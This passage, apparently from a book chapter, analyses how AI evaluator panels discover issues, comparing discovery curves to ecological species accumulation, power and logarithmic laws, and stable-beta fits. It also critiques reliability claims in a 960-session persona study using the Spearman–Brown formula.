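| 32 | 58.1 | 46.2 | 50.9 | 52.5 | 60.2 |
| 160 | 96.8 | 46.7 | 61.9 | 77.8 | 141.8 |

At eight evaluators, all four equations are within two issues of the true count, and one real panel could easily differ from the average by that much. At 160 evaluators, the predictions range from 47 to 142. The power curve is the closest at 32 evaluators, but by 160 it predicts more issues than the system contains. Each equation has two adjustable constants, which are enough to fit the data closely. Beyond the data, its predictions depend on its assumptions about rare issues, few of which the panel has seen.

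Colwell and Coddington report a field test by Michael Palmer, a plant ecologist who knew every species of tree and shrub in 30 plots of 1,000 square metres. He sampled 40 small squares in each plot, about 8% of its area, and extended the fitted curves to the whole plot. The power curve gave extreme overestimates. The logarithmic curve did much better, though not as well as some methods that use the counts of the rarest species. The Michaelis–Menten curve put the total for the Costa Rican soil samples at 35 to 37 species, close to the 34 that had germinated, but the curve for those samples had already nearly levelled off.

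Estimates can disagree just as much when data are plentiful. Hubbell discusses a survey that recorded 4,970 tree species in 1,170 plots across Amazonia. A standard estimate of the minimum total, based on the rarest species in the plots, gives 5,577. Fitting an abundance distribution with a very long tail to the same data gives about 16,000. Plant collections already hold more than 12,500 Amazonian tree species, so 5,577 is far too low even as a minimum.

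Colwell and Coddington advise ecologists to test several equations against complete inventories before trusting any of them. They also consider it often more useful in practice to predict how many species a given amount of extra effort would add than to estimate the total. A team deciding whether to add a fifth evaluator needs only to predict how many new issues that evaluator would find, which is also safer than estimating the total number of issues.

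No single equation fits best in every community. *Plant species accumulation curves are determined by evenness and spatial aggregation* (DeMalach, Saiz and colleagues, 2018) compared three of the four curves, all but the negative exponential, at 233 dryland sites on six continents. At each site, botanists had recorded the perennial plants in 80 small squares. The logarithmic curve fitted best at 48% of the sites, Michaelis–Menten at 34% and the power curve at 18%. Still, the logarithmic curve explained 99% of the variation at the median site, so it fitted well at many sites where another curve fitted better.

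**Evenness**, or how similar the species are in abundance, was only a modest predictor of which curve fit best. Michaelis–Menten fit best most often where abundances were similar, while the power and logarithmic curves fit best about equally often where a few species dominated. Drylands have few species, so power curves may be more common in richer places such as tropical forests.

Jung and Na fitted a power law to their issue counts and compared it to species accumulation. Species curves do support the general pattern that common things are found first and rare ones later, but they often don't follow a power law, so the comparison is not evidence that issue counts do.

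### One habitat or many

Colwell and Coddington reserve the term "species accumulation curve" for an area of roughly uniform habitat. A **species–area curve** covers larger regions, where adding area also adds new habitats. Its usual equation is a power law, with area in place of the number of samples.

Their example of hummingbirds in Costa Rica shows the difference. Ornithologists have recorded 25 species at La Selva in the lowlands, 14 at Monteverde (1,400 metres) and five at a site at 3,100 metres. No species occurs at all three. More days at La Selva would bring an observer closer to the full list of species there, while a trip up the mountain would add species that don't live at La Selva.

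Rerunning an AI agent on the same tasks with the same instructions is like spending another day at La Selva. Giving it new tasks, or adding a different kind of user, is more like going up the mountain. Perfetti's online music shop, where each shopper wanted a different product, falls between the two. If a team adds new tasks along with new evaluators, its curve may stay steep because the panel is covering more of the system. An equation fitted to that curve would then overestimate how many more issues extra evaluators could find on the original tasks.

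Colwell and Coddington suggest a check for mixed habitats. An ecologist pools all the individuals, reassigns them to the samples at random and draws the expected curve. If it rises significantly more steeply than the observed curve, the samples differ by more than chance. An evaluation team would have to adapt the check, because random reassignment can give one evaluator the same issue twice, which flattens the expected curve.

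### How far issues resemble species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) develops a similar comparison for fuzzing, which tests software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is a sample, and each behaviour it triggers in the program, such as a crash, is a species. For panels of evaluators, the terms match as follows.

| Ecology | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Species | Distinct issue |
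| Individual animal or plant | Report |
| Trap, plot or other sample | Evaluator |
| All the samples in a survey | Panel |
| Chance that one sample contains the species | Detection probability |
| Species that the method can catch | Reachable issues |
| Species accumulation curve | Discovery curve |

The fifth row is close to abundance but not identical to it. A thousand ants of one species may all live in a single nest, so that 99 plots out of 100 contain none. The chance of finding the species in any one plot is then 1%, and the discovery curve depends on that chance rather than on the number of ants.

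The arithmetic carries over completely from ecology to evaluation, because rarefaction needs only a table of crosses, whose columns can be beetle species or faults in a banking service. The limits of a sampling method carry over too. A trap on the ground won't catch insects that never leave the treetops, however many nights it stays out. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* makes the same point about fuzzing, where statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of fault the testing tool can recognize.

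The comparison is weaker on what counts as one issue. A zoologist can compare a beetle with named specimens in a museum, and a colleague who disagrees can examine the same beetle. Issues have no such catalogue, which is why Liu and colleagues could get lists of different lengths from the same reviews. Gotelli and Colwell show how much breadth matters by counting hummingbirds both by species and by genus, the broader group to which related species belong. The count of genera levels off sooner, as it must when groups are broader. Ecologists say which of the two they are counting. Teams that count issues will use the same word for both, although a loose merging rule may in effect produce genera and a strict one species.

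Unlike traps, evaluators also choose where to look. Colwell and Coddington warn that collectors tend to neglect the habitats of species they have already found, which distorts a curve plotted against hours of work. Something similar happens if a team shows each AI agent the earlier findings and tells it to look for something new. What the fifth agent finds then depends on the first four, so averaging the curve over different orders of the agents would describe panels that never existed. Fuzzing tools also adapt to earlier results, yet Böhme found that the ecologists' estimates had reasonably low bias for one such tool, in tests on six programs totalling 8.2 months of running time. But software identified each behaviour in those tests, so they don't show that the estimates would work as well for issues that someone has to sort by meaning.

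Finally, a reported issue may not exist. A beetle in a trap is real even if the collector misidentifies it, although Li and Li note that such errors can keep adding rare "species" to a survey. Jung and Na counted observations from their agents' diaries without independently verifying that they were failures of the system. In a later chapter on estimating species numbers, Gotelli and Colwell treat the observed count as an underestimate of the true total. A team can't assume the same of unchecked reports, because its list may include false issues as well as miss real ones.

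## When discovery grows as a power of panel size

If a system has a fixed number of issues, discovery can follow a power law over a range of panel sizes but not indefinitely, because the curve must flatten as the issues run out. Whether it does depends on how many more issues there are at each lower detection probability.

### From the tail to the exponent

Suppose that 100 issues in a large system have a detection probability above 1/100, 200 have one above 1/400, and 400 have one above 1/1,600. Each time the threshold falls to a quarter of its value, the number of issues above it doubles. In general, for small thresholds *x*,

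issues with *p* above *x* = *K* × *x*^(−*s*),

where *K* is a constant and *s* is between 0 and 1. In the example, *K* is 10 and *s* is 0.5. Differentiating this formula shows that the number of issues with a detection probability near *p* rises like *p*^(−1−*s*) as *p* falls.

A panel of *n* evaluators finds most of the issues that a single evaluator has a probability *p* well above 1/*n* of finding, and misses most of those with *p* well below 1/*n*. The number of distinct issues found should therefore be roughly proportional to the number with *p* above 1/*n*, which is *K* × *n*^*s*. If *s* = 1/2, going from 100 evaluators to 400 lowers the threshold from 1/100 to 1/400 and doubles the number of issues above it.

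This argument leaves out the issues whose detection probability *p* is below 1/*n*. Each is unlikely to be found, but there are so many that their small chances could add up. On average, *n* evaluators file *np* reports of each such issue. Summing *np* over all these issues gives *K* × *n*^*s* × *s*/(1 − *s*), which is also proportional to *n*^*s*, so the rare issues raise the curve without changing its exponent.

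The exact constant comes from the formula for the expected count, with an integral in place of the sum:

expected distinct issues = ∫ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] × *sK* *p*^(−1−*s*) d*p*.

For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*). Writing *u* for *np* then turns the integral into *n*^*s* times another integral that, for large *n*, no longer depends on *n*. The result is

expected distinct issues ≈ Γ(1 − *s*) × *K* × *n*^*s*,

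where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Since Γ(0.5) is about 1.77, 100 evaluators find about 177 issues in the example and 400 find about 354.

Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, proved this result for random detection probabilities and showed that the actual count approaches the expected one as the number of samples grows. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, showed the converse, that if the expected count keeps growing like *n*^*s*, the tail must have this form, apart from factors that change very slowly, such as logarithms.

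If *s* were 1 or more, each evaluator would file infinitely many reports on average. If *s* is 0, growth is logarithmic. Gnedin and colleagues give an example in which each item is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before. If each issue is half as likely to be found as the previous one, doubling the panel reveals about one more issue on average, however large the panel already is.

In a large panel, the share of distinct issues that are singletons roughly estimates the local exponent. This is because each singleton has a one-in-*n* chance of belonging to the last evaluator in a random order, so that evaluator adds *Q*1/*n* issues on average. Gnedin and colleagues proved that under a true power law, the singleton share settles at *s*. If the share keeps falling as the panel grows, the local exponent is falling too, and the curve is not yet following a power law.

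### The same law for words

Linguists found this pattern when counting words. Under **Zipf's law**, a word's frequency in a text falls roughly as a power of its rank. With an exponent of 1, the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, and the third appears a third as often. Under **Heaps' law**, the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent typically between 0.4 and 0.6 for English.

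Ranking issues from easiest to hardest to detect turns the tail formula into Zipf's law, with the detection probability at rank *r* proportional to *r*^(−1/*s*). A Zipf exponent α above 1 therefore corresponds to a Heaps exponent of 1/α. In *Complete asymptotic type-token relationship for growing complex systems*, Rosillo-Rodes, Hébert-Dufresne and Dodds (2025) derived this relation without random sampling, using an idealized text whose word counts follow a Zipf curve as it grows.

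Their formula also shows that the exponent can approach its long-run value slowly. If α is 1.25, the long-run exponent, 1/α, is 0.8. As the vocabulary grows from 10 to 100 words, the local exponent is only 0.72, and from 100 to 1,000 it is 0.76. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, a 2010 analysis of finite systems, also found that 1/α is the correct exponent only when the system is very large.

Researchers disagree about how well real texts obey Heaps' law. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues note that a straight line on logarithmic axes fits their model well for any α once the system is large enough, which they think explains why so many studies report the law. *Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems* (2014) argues that a careful definition of Zipf's law leads to a different curve when words are drawn at random, and that Heaps' law is not even a rough approximation for real texts.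 A curve can look nearly straight in a plot and still bend enough that its exponent predicts growth in longer texts poorly.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

The best test so far of the power law for AI evaluators comes from software bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025. They searched the next 18 months of changes for fixes to bugs that were already in the code on that date, and found 2,457. Coding agents saw only the old code, had no internet access, and had to report any bugs they could find.

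When an agent examined each project in a single session, it reported fewer than 100 findings across all 20 projects, so Paina and colleagues divided the code into 740 batches of files and gave each batch its own session. One run covers all 740 batches and counts here as one evaluator. The team made ten runs with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna and five with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

To merge the reports, a language model judged whether fixing the cause of one finding would also fix the other. Luna's ten runs produced 27,737 reports, which merged into 7,472 distinct findings. These totals include findings whether or not the project's maintainers fixed them.

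| Runs pooled | GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 2,636 | 7,770 |
| 5 | 5,689 | 15,233 |
| 10 | 7,472 | – |

Paina and colleagues fitted these data with a **stable-beta process**. This model has an unlimited supply of possible findings, each with its own fixed chance of appearing in a run. Its three parameters are the average number of findings per run, a "concentration" *c* that affects how much runs overlap, and a "discount", which is the exponent *s*. The number of findings with probability near *p* is proportional to

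*p*^(−1−*s*) × (1 − *p*)^(*c*+*s*−1).

As *p* approaches 0, the first factor produces the power-law tail. If *c* + *s* is below 1, the second factor grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, so the model also has a stable core of findings that almost every run reports.

The discount *s* gets its name because the model subtracts it from the number of runs in which a finding has appeared. After *r* runs, a finding that appeared in *m* of them has a chance of (*m* − *s*)/(*r* + *c*) of appearing in the next run. With Luna's fitted values, a finding from all ten runs has a 95% chance of appearing in an eleventh. A finding from only one has a 7% chance, below its rate so far of 10%, because subtracting *s* reduces a small *m* by a larger proportion.

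The fit gave an *s* of 0.29 for Luna and 0.26 for Muse Spark. Paina and colleagues compared the model with two others that have a finite pool of findings. One is the equal-probability model, and the other is the Beta-binomial model, in which probabilities vary according to a flexible two-parameter curve. They tested all three on the number of findings that appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on. The table shows what each model's published parameters imply for Luna.

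| Model | Distinct findings after 5 runs | Found in only 1 of 10 runs | Found in all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | 6,680 | 560 | 0 |
| Beta-binomial | 5,960 | 2,320 | 400 |
| Stable-beta | 5,680 | 2,950 | 555 |

All three models match the total of 7,472 findings after ten runs, but only the stable-beta process comes close to the 5,689 after five. The equal-probability model has no core, and it implies a pool of 7,577 findings, which would mean that ten runs had found almost everything. The statistical test decisively rejected both finite-pool models for both agents. It did not reject the stable-beta process, although the result for Luna was fairly close to the usual cutoff (*p*-value 0.064). The test for Muse Spark was easier to pass because it fitted two parameters to only five counts.

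The supply of findings could still be finite. Suppose Luna's fitted tail stopped at a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run. The pool would then contain about 54,000 findings, and the curve would eventually level off. But after ten runs, the expected total would be only about 22 findings lower than without that cutoff, too small a difference to detect. The test rejected two specific finite pools, and one with a longer tail could have passed. Gnedin and colleagues note more generally that models with infinitely many species can approximate large, finite populations.

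### Local and long-run exponents

Luna's fitted exponent of 0.29 is lower than any exponent calculated directly from its counts. The calculated exponent is log(7,472/2,636) / log(10), or 0.45, between one run and ten, and 0.39 between five runs and ten. Muse Spark's fitted exponent of 0.26 is also lower than the 0.42 calculated between one run and five.

The fitted exponent describes growth in the long run, when nearly all new findings come from the far tail. Beyond the first few runs, Luna's fitted curve is close to

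distinct findings = 5,080 × *n*^0.287 − 2,340.

Subtracting 2,340 makes a large difference when the total is about 7,500 but much less when it is 35,000, so the local exponent falls towards 0.287 as runs accumulate. The table extends the fitted curve well beyond the data to show how many runs this takes.

| Runs | Distinct findings | Local exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,636 | – |
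| 5 | 5,689 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 7,472 | 0.39 |
| 100 (fitted curve) | 16,700 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 (fitted curve) | 34,600 | 0.32 |

Between 100 and 1,000 runs, the local exponent would still be above its long-run value. In Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues' model with α at 1.25, the local exponent instead approached its long-run value from below. An exponent measured on a small panel can therefore be higher or lower than the long-run value.

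The choice of exponent matters for planning. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, studied AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on the ones they accept. They found that with a Zipf tail, the effort needed to reach *D* distinct discoveries grows like *D*^α. With the corresponding *s* of 0.287, α is about 3.5, so doubling the discoveries takes about 11 times the effort.

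The full fitted curve, whose local exponent falls gradually as runs are added, gives an estimated total of 71 runs to double Luna's 7,472 findings. Using a single fixed exponent gives 46 runs with the exponent for runs one to ten, 58 with the exponent for runs five to ten, and 112 with the long-run exponent applied immediately. The estimate of 58 is closer to 71 than 112 is, but it is too low because it assumes that the exponent stops falling.

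### Do catalogues of failure types grow logarithmically?

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a slower law for the failures of language models. They consider a model in a fixed setting, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction with the same tools and the same standard for an acceptable answer. After *T* observed failures, they suggest, the number of named types of recurring failure is at most

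*A* + *k* × ln *T*,

until it reaches the total number of types in that setting. Here *A* and *k* are constants. They present this as an assumption based on experience and acknowledge that Zipf's law would lead to a power law instead.

Arbuzov and colleagues use a *k* of 1.85 for planning. At that value, finding five more types requires about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many. If this is right, a team could soon learn the common types in its setting but would struggle to find the rest by collecting more failures.

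The evidence is a set of published catalogues, each with roughly 8 to 20 types based on 10,000 to 300,000 failures. Setting *A* to 0 and dividing each number of types by ln *T* gives values of *k* from 0.87 to 1.85. But one total per catalogue isn't enough to determine the shape of the curve. A catalogue with 17 types after 10,000 failures fits 1.85 × ln *T* and *T*^0.31 equally well, yet at 100,000 failures the first formula gives 21 types and the second gives 35.

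Arbuzov and colleagues concede that "these endpoint counts are not discovery curves". They say the missing test is to take samples of different sizes from one fixed setting and count the types in each.

The number of types also depends on how broadly the researchers define them. Paina and colleagues sorted their bugs into 33 types after asking a language model to propose between 25 and 40, so the count partly reflects that request. Their individual findings are evidence against logarithmic growth, because the Beta-binomial fit moved as close to the logarithmic case (*s* = 0) as its limits allowed and was still poor. The two proposals could both be right if the number of broad types grows logarithmically while the number of individual bugs within them follows something closer to a power law.

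### What a straight line can show

Researchers often test for a power law by fitting a straight line to the counts on logarithmic axes and reporting *R*², the share of the variation in the logged counts that the line accounts for. An *R*² of 1 is a perfect fit.

A high *R*² can occur without a power law. In the invented system with 100 issues, a line through the expected counts at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 evaluators has a slope of 0.58 and an *R*² of 0.992, even though the system has only three groups of issues and no power-law tail. The local exponents show that the counts follow a curve rather than a straight line.

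| Evaluators | Local exponent |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.70 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.56 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.50 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.48 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.43 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.27 |

If the panel stopped at 32 evaluators, the exponent might seem to be settling just below 0.5. It falls more sharply only after the panel has found most of the 80 hardest issues, which takes more than about 50 evaluators because each evaluator has a 1/50 chance of detecting any given one. The curve up to 32 evaluators mainly provides information about issues with detection probabilities above about 1/32, and little about harder ones.

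Within the fitted range of panel sizes, the line stays within about 9% of the true count, so a team could use it to estimate what 12 or 20 evaluators would find, or to compare two kinds of evaluator over the same panel sizes. Beyond that range, the line soon predicts more issues than the system contains. The same caution about extrapolating applies to other exponents fitted over a 32-fold range of panel sizes, including the 0.69 that Jung and Na measured.

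*R*² is high partly because it compares the fitted line with a flat one, and no one expects a discovery curve to be flat. Any steadily rising curve will tend to have a high *R*². If all 100 issues were equally likely to be found, the curve would have nearly levelled off by 32 evaluators, but a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes would still have an *R*² of 0.98.

Errors in cumulative counts also carry forward. If the first eight evaluators find unusually many issues, most of that surplus remains in the totals for 16 and 32. The points share much of their data, so they are not separate confirmations of the line. Averaging over many orders of the evaluators smooths the curve but adds no new evaluators.

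The number of evaluators who reported each issue is a more sensitive test of a model than the discovery curve, as the singletons in Nielsen and Landauer's office package showed. For Luna, the Beta-binomial model's curve would look like a good fit on a plot, but the model implies about 630 fewer singletons than the stable-beta process does.

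## The 960-session study of AI evaluator panels

Jung and Na's exponent of 0.69 comes from conversations between AI evaluators and chatbots. The same conversations produced quality scores, so we can compare how one set of evaluators performs at scoring and at finding issues.

### Personas, tasks and diaries

Jung and Na wrote 32 personas and had a language model play each one as a chatbot user. Each persona has an age, an occupation, a home region, a level of expertise and a score between 0 and 1 for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One is a retired 62-year-old nurse from Latin America, and another is the 46-year-old technology chief of a large American company. Eight are experts, 17 are intermediate and seven are novices. The profiles cover every combination of high and low on the first four traits, with two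 personas for each, but neuroticism varies only between 0.36 and 0.58.

The 15 tasks cover five domains, with three each from software development, online shopping, education, healthcare and business software. In one task, the user wants help with intermittent timeout errors. In each session, one evaluator works through one task with the chatbot and keeps a hidden diary. A separate group of language models gives the session a quality score between 0 and 1 and uses the diary to list the session's issues.

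Each of the 32 evaluators did all 15 tasks, for a total of 480 sessions. Jung and Na ran this full set twice, with a different pair of models each time. In the first pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the chatbot. In the second, both models had openly available weights: GLM-5 played the users and DeepSeek V3.2 was the chatbot. The 960 sessions cost $229, or about 24 cents each.

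A program merged the reports by converting each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouping reports whose lists were similar enough. Jung and Na then counted the distinct issues for panels of 1 to 32 evaluators.

### The discovery curve

The fitted curve for the first pair of models is

distinct issues = 7.8 × *n*^0.69,

with an *R*² of 0.999. It gives 20 issues for four evaluators, 33 for eight and 85 for 32. Each added evaluator contributed an average of 4.7 new issues between panels of one and four, but only 2.0 between panels of 16 and 32. The second pair had a similar exponent. Slightly looser or stricter merging moves the exponent between 0.62 and 0.76.

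Some of the published figures don't lie on this curve. Jung and Na write that four evaluators find 3.3 times as many issues as one, but the fit gives 4^0.69, or 2.6. They put eight evaluators at 42% of the 32-evaluator total, where the fit gives 38%. The first gap seems to come from the count for a single evaluator. If the ratio is 3.3 and the three added evaluators contribute 4.7 issues each, then one evaluator finds about 6.1 issues and four find about 20.2. The fit gives 7.8 for one evaluator and 20.3 for four.

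A fit with an *R*² of 0.999 can still miss one point by 1.7 issues. If Jung and Na fitted the raw counts at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 evaluators, that error would lower *R*² by less than 0.001, because the large totals account for most of the variation. On logarithmic axes, the same error would lower *R*² to about 0.99. They may also have left the single evaluator out of the fit.

The gaps matter more for extrapolation. The two published ratios imply a local exponent of 0.86 between one and four evaluators, and 0.63 between eight and 32. The curve therefore seems to bend on logarithmic axes, with 0.69 being an average across the bend. Doubling the panel from 32 to 64 would increase the number of issues by 61% at an exponent of 0.69 but by 54% at 0.63, and by less if the exponent kept falling.

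The counts appear to be averages per task. Merging removed 75% of the reports at 32 evaluators, so the 85 distinct issues would have come from about 340 reports, or 11 per evaluator. That is close to the average of 13 reports per session in a smaller experiment with the same kind of persona. If the counts had pooled all 15 tasks, each evaluator would have contributed reports from 15 sessions, or about 200 reports. Merging also appears to have shortened even a single evaluator's list, from about 11 reports to between six and eight issues.

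The number of reports depends heavily on which models list the issues. On three tasks, Jung and Na tried weaker models in each role. With a weaker model playing the users, reports per session fell from 13.2 to 10.7. With weaker models scoring the sessions and listing the issues, they fell to 7.7. A team that switched only these models to weaker ones could therefore get a much lower discovery curve from equally capable evaluators.

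Each session cost 24 cents, and the last evaluators on the panel found new issues for about 12 cents each. Under Nielsen and Landauer's rule, that price would justify a panel far larger than 32 if each issue were worth anything close to $1,000. But the issues are unverified, and a team using such a panel would probably spend much more on reading and checking them than on the sessions.

### Reliability and the Spearman–Brown formula

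Jung and Na measured how steady the scores are using the intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it in general terms as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest is the variation between tasks, because some tasks go better than others and a good evaluator's scores should reflect this.

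For the first pair of models, differences between tasks accounted for 29.0% of the variance in scores and differences between evaluators for 0.3%, so one evaluator's reliability is 0.29. The remaining 70.6% combines chance with any tendency of a particular persona to score a particular task high or low. The scores alone can't separate the two because each evaluator did each task only once.

Averaging over a panel keeps the variation between tasks and reduces the rest. With *n* independent evaluators, the unwanted variance in the mean is 1/*n* of what it is for one. Eight evaluators therefore have a reliability of 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.71/8), or 0.77. In general, if *R* is the reliability of one evaluator,

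reliability of *n* evaluators = *nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*).

This is the **Spearman–Brown formula**. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910, and psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. A reliability of 0.77 means that if two separate panels of eight scored the same tasks, their average scores should correlate at about 0.77.

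The table compares the formula with the published values for the main study and for a control in which the evaluators had no personas.

| Evaluators | With personas | Formula, starting from 0.290 | Without personas | Formula, starting from 0.297 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.290 | – | 0.297 | – |
| 4 | 0.621 | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| 8 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.754 | 0.772 |
| 16 | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.871 |
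| 32 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

A starting value of 0.2904, which rounds to 0.290, reproduces all five values with personas to three decimal places. This suggests that Jung and Na calculated that curve from a single breakdown of the variance rather than from separate panels of each size. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* sets out the standard formulas for one rater and for the average of several, for a study of dental advice. Both formulas use the same three quantities, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other exactly. If Jung and Na calculated the curve this way, the match follows from algebra and is not evidence about how real panels of four or eight behave.

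Studies that averaged over every possible panel of each size provide better evidence. In *Quantifying how AI Panels improve precision*, Beale (2026) had five AI systems score 200 company directors as candidates for board positions. He measured how well each panel identified the candidates ranked highest by a weighted average of all five systems' scores. For the first of the study's five companies, his index rose from 0.59 with one system to 0.73 with two, 0.80 with three and 0.85 with four. The formula predicted 0.71, 0.78 and 0.83. The observed values may be slightly too high, since the systems on a panel also contributed to the average used to judge it.

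The formula also works fairly well for people. In *Better Together*, people rated intelligence reports against US standards for analysis. The average reliability was 0.50 for two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for 15. From the two-rater value, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for 15.

Like the five-user rule, the formula can fail when its assumptions don't hold. *A standard for test reliability in group research* points out that predicting the effect of more raters only makes sense if similar raters could be added. If the raters are a child's parents, for instance, there are no more parents to add. Jung and Na warn that choosing the most suitable evaluators for each task may have made their panels more reliable than random ones.

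### Why the score curve is not logarithmic

In Jung and Na's results, doubling the panel from four evaluators to eight adds 0.145 to the reliability, but doubling it from 16 to 32 adds only 0.061. They describe the score curve as logarithmic, although a logarithmic curve would rise by the same amount with each doubling. A logarithmic curve fitted to the five published values would pass 1, the highest possible reliability, at about 35 evaluators. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.96 for 64 evaluators and never reaches 1.

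Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *R* gives *n* / (*B* + *n*), where *B* is (1 − *R*)/*R*. This is the Michaelis–Menten curve that ecologists fit to species counts, with a ceiling of 1. For a starting reliability of 0.29, *B* is about 2.4, so a panel of two or three evaluators is about halfway to the ceiling.

Jung and Na conclude that scores stabilize about twice as fast as discoveries. They compare the two at eight evaluators, where reliability is 82% of its value at 32 evaluators and discovery is 42% of its value at 32. The table below compares them at other panel sizes, using the fitted curve for discoveries.

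| Evaluators | Reliability, share of 32-evaluator value | Distinct issues, share of 32-evaluator value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 9% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 67% | 24% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 82% | 38% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 93% | 62% | 1.5 |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The ratio is near two only for panels of about eight evaluators, and it depends on the size of the study's largest panel, which serves as the reference. Reliability has a ceiling, and 32 evaluators are already close to it, but nobody knows how many issues remain undiscovered. If both curves continued to 128 evaluators and we used that panel as the reference, eight evaluators would reach 78% of its reliability but only 15% of its discoveries, a ratio of more than five.

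Comparing the panel sizes needed to reach the same share gives a different ratio. Eight evaluators reach 82% of the 32-evaluator reliability, but finding 82% of the issues takes 24, three times as many. Scores do settle sooner than issue counts over the range that Jung and Na studied, but a team can't assume that they will settle "twice as fast" with a different panel.

Increasing the panel from eight evaluators to 32 raises reliability by only 0.16, but it halves the typical error in the panel's mean score, which is another measure of steadiness. A team that needs to detect a small change between two versions of a chatbot may find the extra evaluators worth paying for.

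Jung and Na suggest four evaluators for continuous monitoring and eight to 12 for periodic audits. According to their fitted curve, four would find 24% of the issues that 32 would, and eight to 12 would find 38% to 51%. Panels of these sizes are therefore better suited to tracking a score than to compiling a thorough list of issues.

### Reliable scores and human scores

The reliability of 0.29 depends on the tasks as much as on the evaluators. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had an AI judge mark short science answers against checklists and measured an error rate of 4.7%. He then simulated other sets of answers with the same error rate, and one reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

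Zhu's coefficient measures consistency between checklist items rather than between judges, but the intraclass correlation depends on spread in the same way. If the variance between Jung and Na's tasks had been half as large, one evaluator's reliability would have been 0.17, and reaching 0.77 would have taken 16 evaluators instead of eight. Even for tasks like theirs, 0.29 is a rough estimate of one evaluator's reliability because they used only 15 tasks. A standard 95% interval is about 0.17 to 0.52, which gives a reliability of about 0.6 to 0.9 for eight evaluators.

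A panel can also be reliable without measuring what its users care about. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. For coherence, the average of three experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.79, and the average of five crowdworkers' ratings had one of 0.83. But the two groups' averages barely correlated with each other (0.01 to 0.07 across the four qualities they rated). An AI judge agreed moderately well with the experts and hardly at all with the crowdworkers.

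Reliability also does not reveal shared mistakes like those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Jung and Na acknowledge that evaluators running on the same model may share a bias toward long or flattering answers.

The researchers also compared the AI scores with people's. They recruited 50 participants online and kept 43 after removing incomplete and duplicate submissions. These participants completed 86 sessions, three to ten per task. Their mean score was 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the AI evaluators. After correcting for 15 comparisons, the researchers found significant differences between the two groups on two tasks, with higher AI scores on both. The larger gap was on a complex creative task in online shopping, where people averaged 0.73 and the AI evaluators 0.91.

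Jung and Na also tested whether an AI evaluator differs from a person more than two people differ from each other. Two people's scores for the same task were 0.20 apart on average. The gap between AI and human scores was 0.013 smaller than that, with a 90% interval from 0.038 smaller to 0.012 larger. The whole interval is within the 0.05 margin they used to define equivalence.

An AI evaluator could achieve that result and still judge individual conversations poorly. If it ignored the conversation and always gave the average human score for the task, it would be closer to a typical person than two people are to each other. A more demanding test is whether people and AI evaluators agree about which tasks went well. Their average scores for the 15 tasks, listed in Jung and Na's appendix, have a correlation of only about 0.22. Small human samples would weaken any correlation, and with 15 tasks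 the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the study can't establish whether they agree. The AI panel's reliability of 0.93 doesn't establish this either.

After each task, participants read three AI evaluators' diaries about the same task and rated how well each matched their own experience. The mean rating was 3.07 out of 5, and 45% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The scores were similar on average, but participants only partly recognized their experience in many of the diaries.

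### The control without personas

Jung and Na conclude from a control experiment that both curve shapes arise without personas. This contradicts their abstract, which describes carefully built personas as necessary for both curves. In the control, they ran 32 identical evaluators with no persona in the instructions through all 15 tasks, adding another 480 sessions. They kept the same chatbot, scoring models and model playing the users. The discovery exponent was 0.67, compared with 0.69 with personas, and the reliability at 32 evaluators was 0.93 in both cases.

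The two exponents differ little in practice. Going from one evaluator to 32 multiplies the number of distinct issues by 10.9 with an exponent of 0.69 and by 10.2 with 0.67. Personas may still increase the number of distinct issues at every panel size, since they increased the number of reports per session in a smaller experiment.

Identical evaluators can find different issues because language models generate text partly at random. One evaluator might mention an error code in its first message while another leaves it out, and the two conversations then expose different weaknesses in the chatbot. Each issue has some probability of coming up in a session, which is all the formula for the expected number of distinct issues requires.

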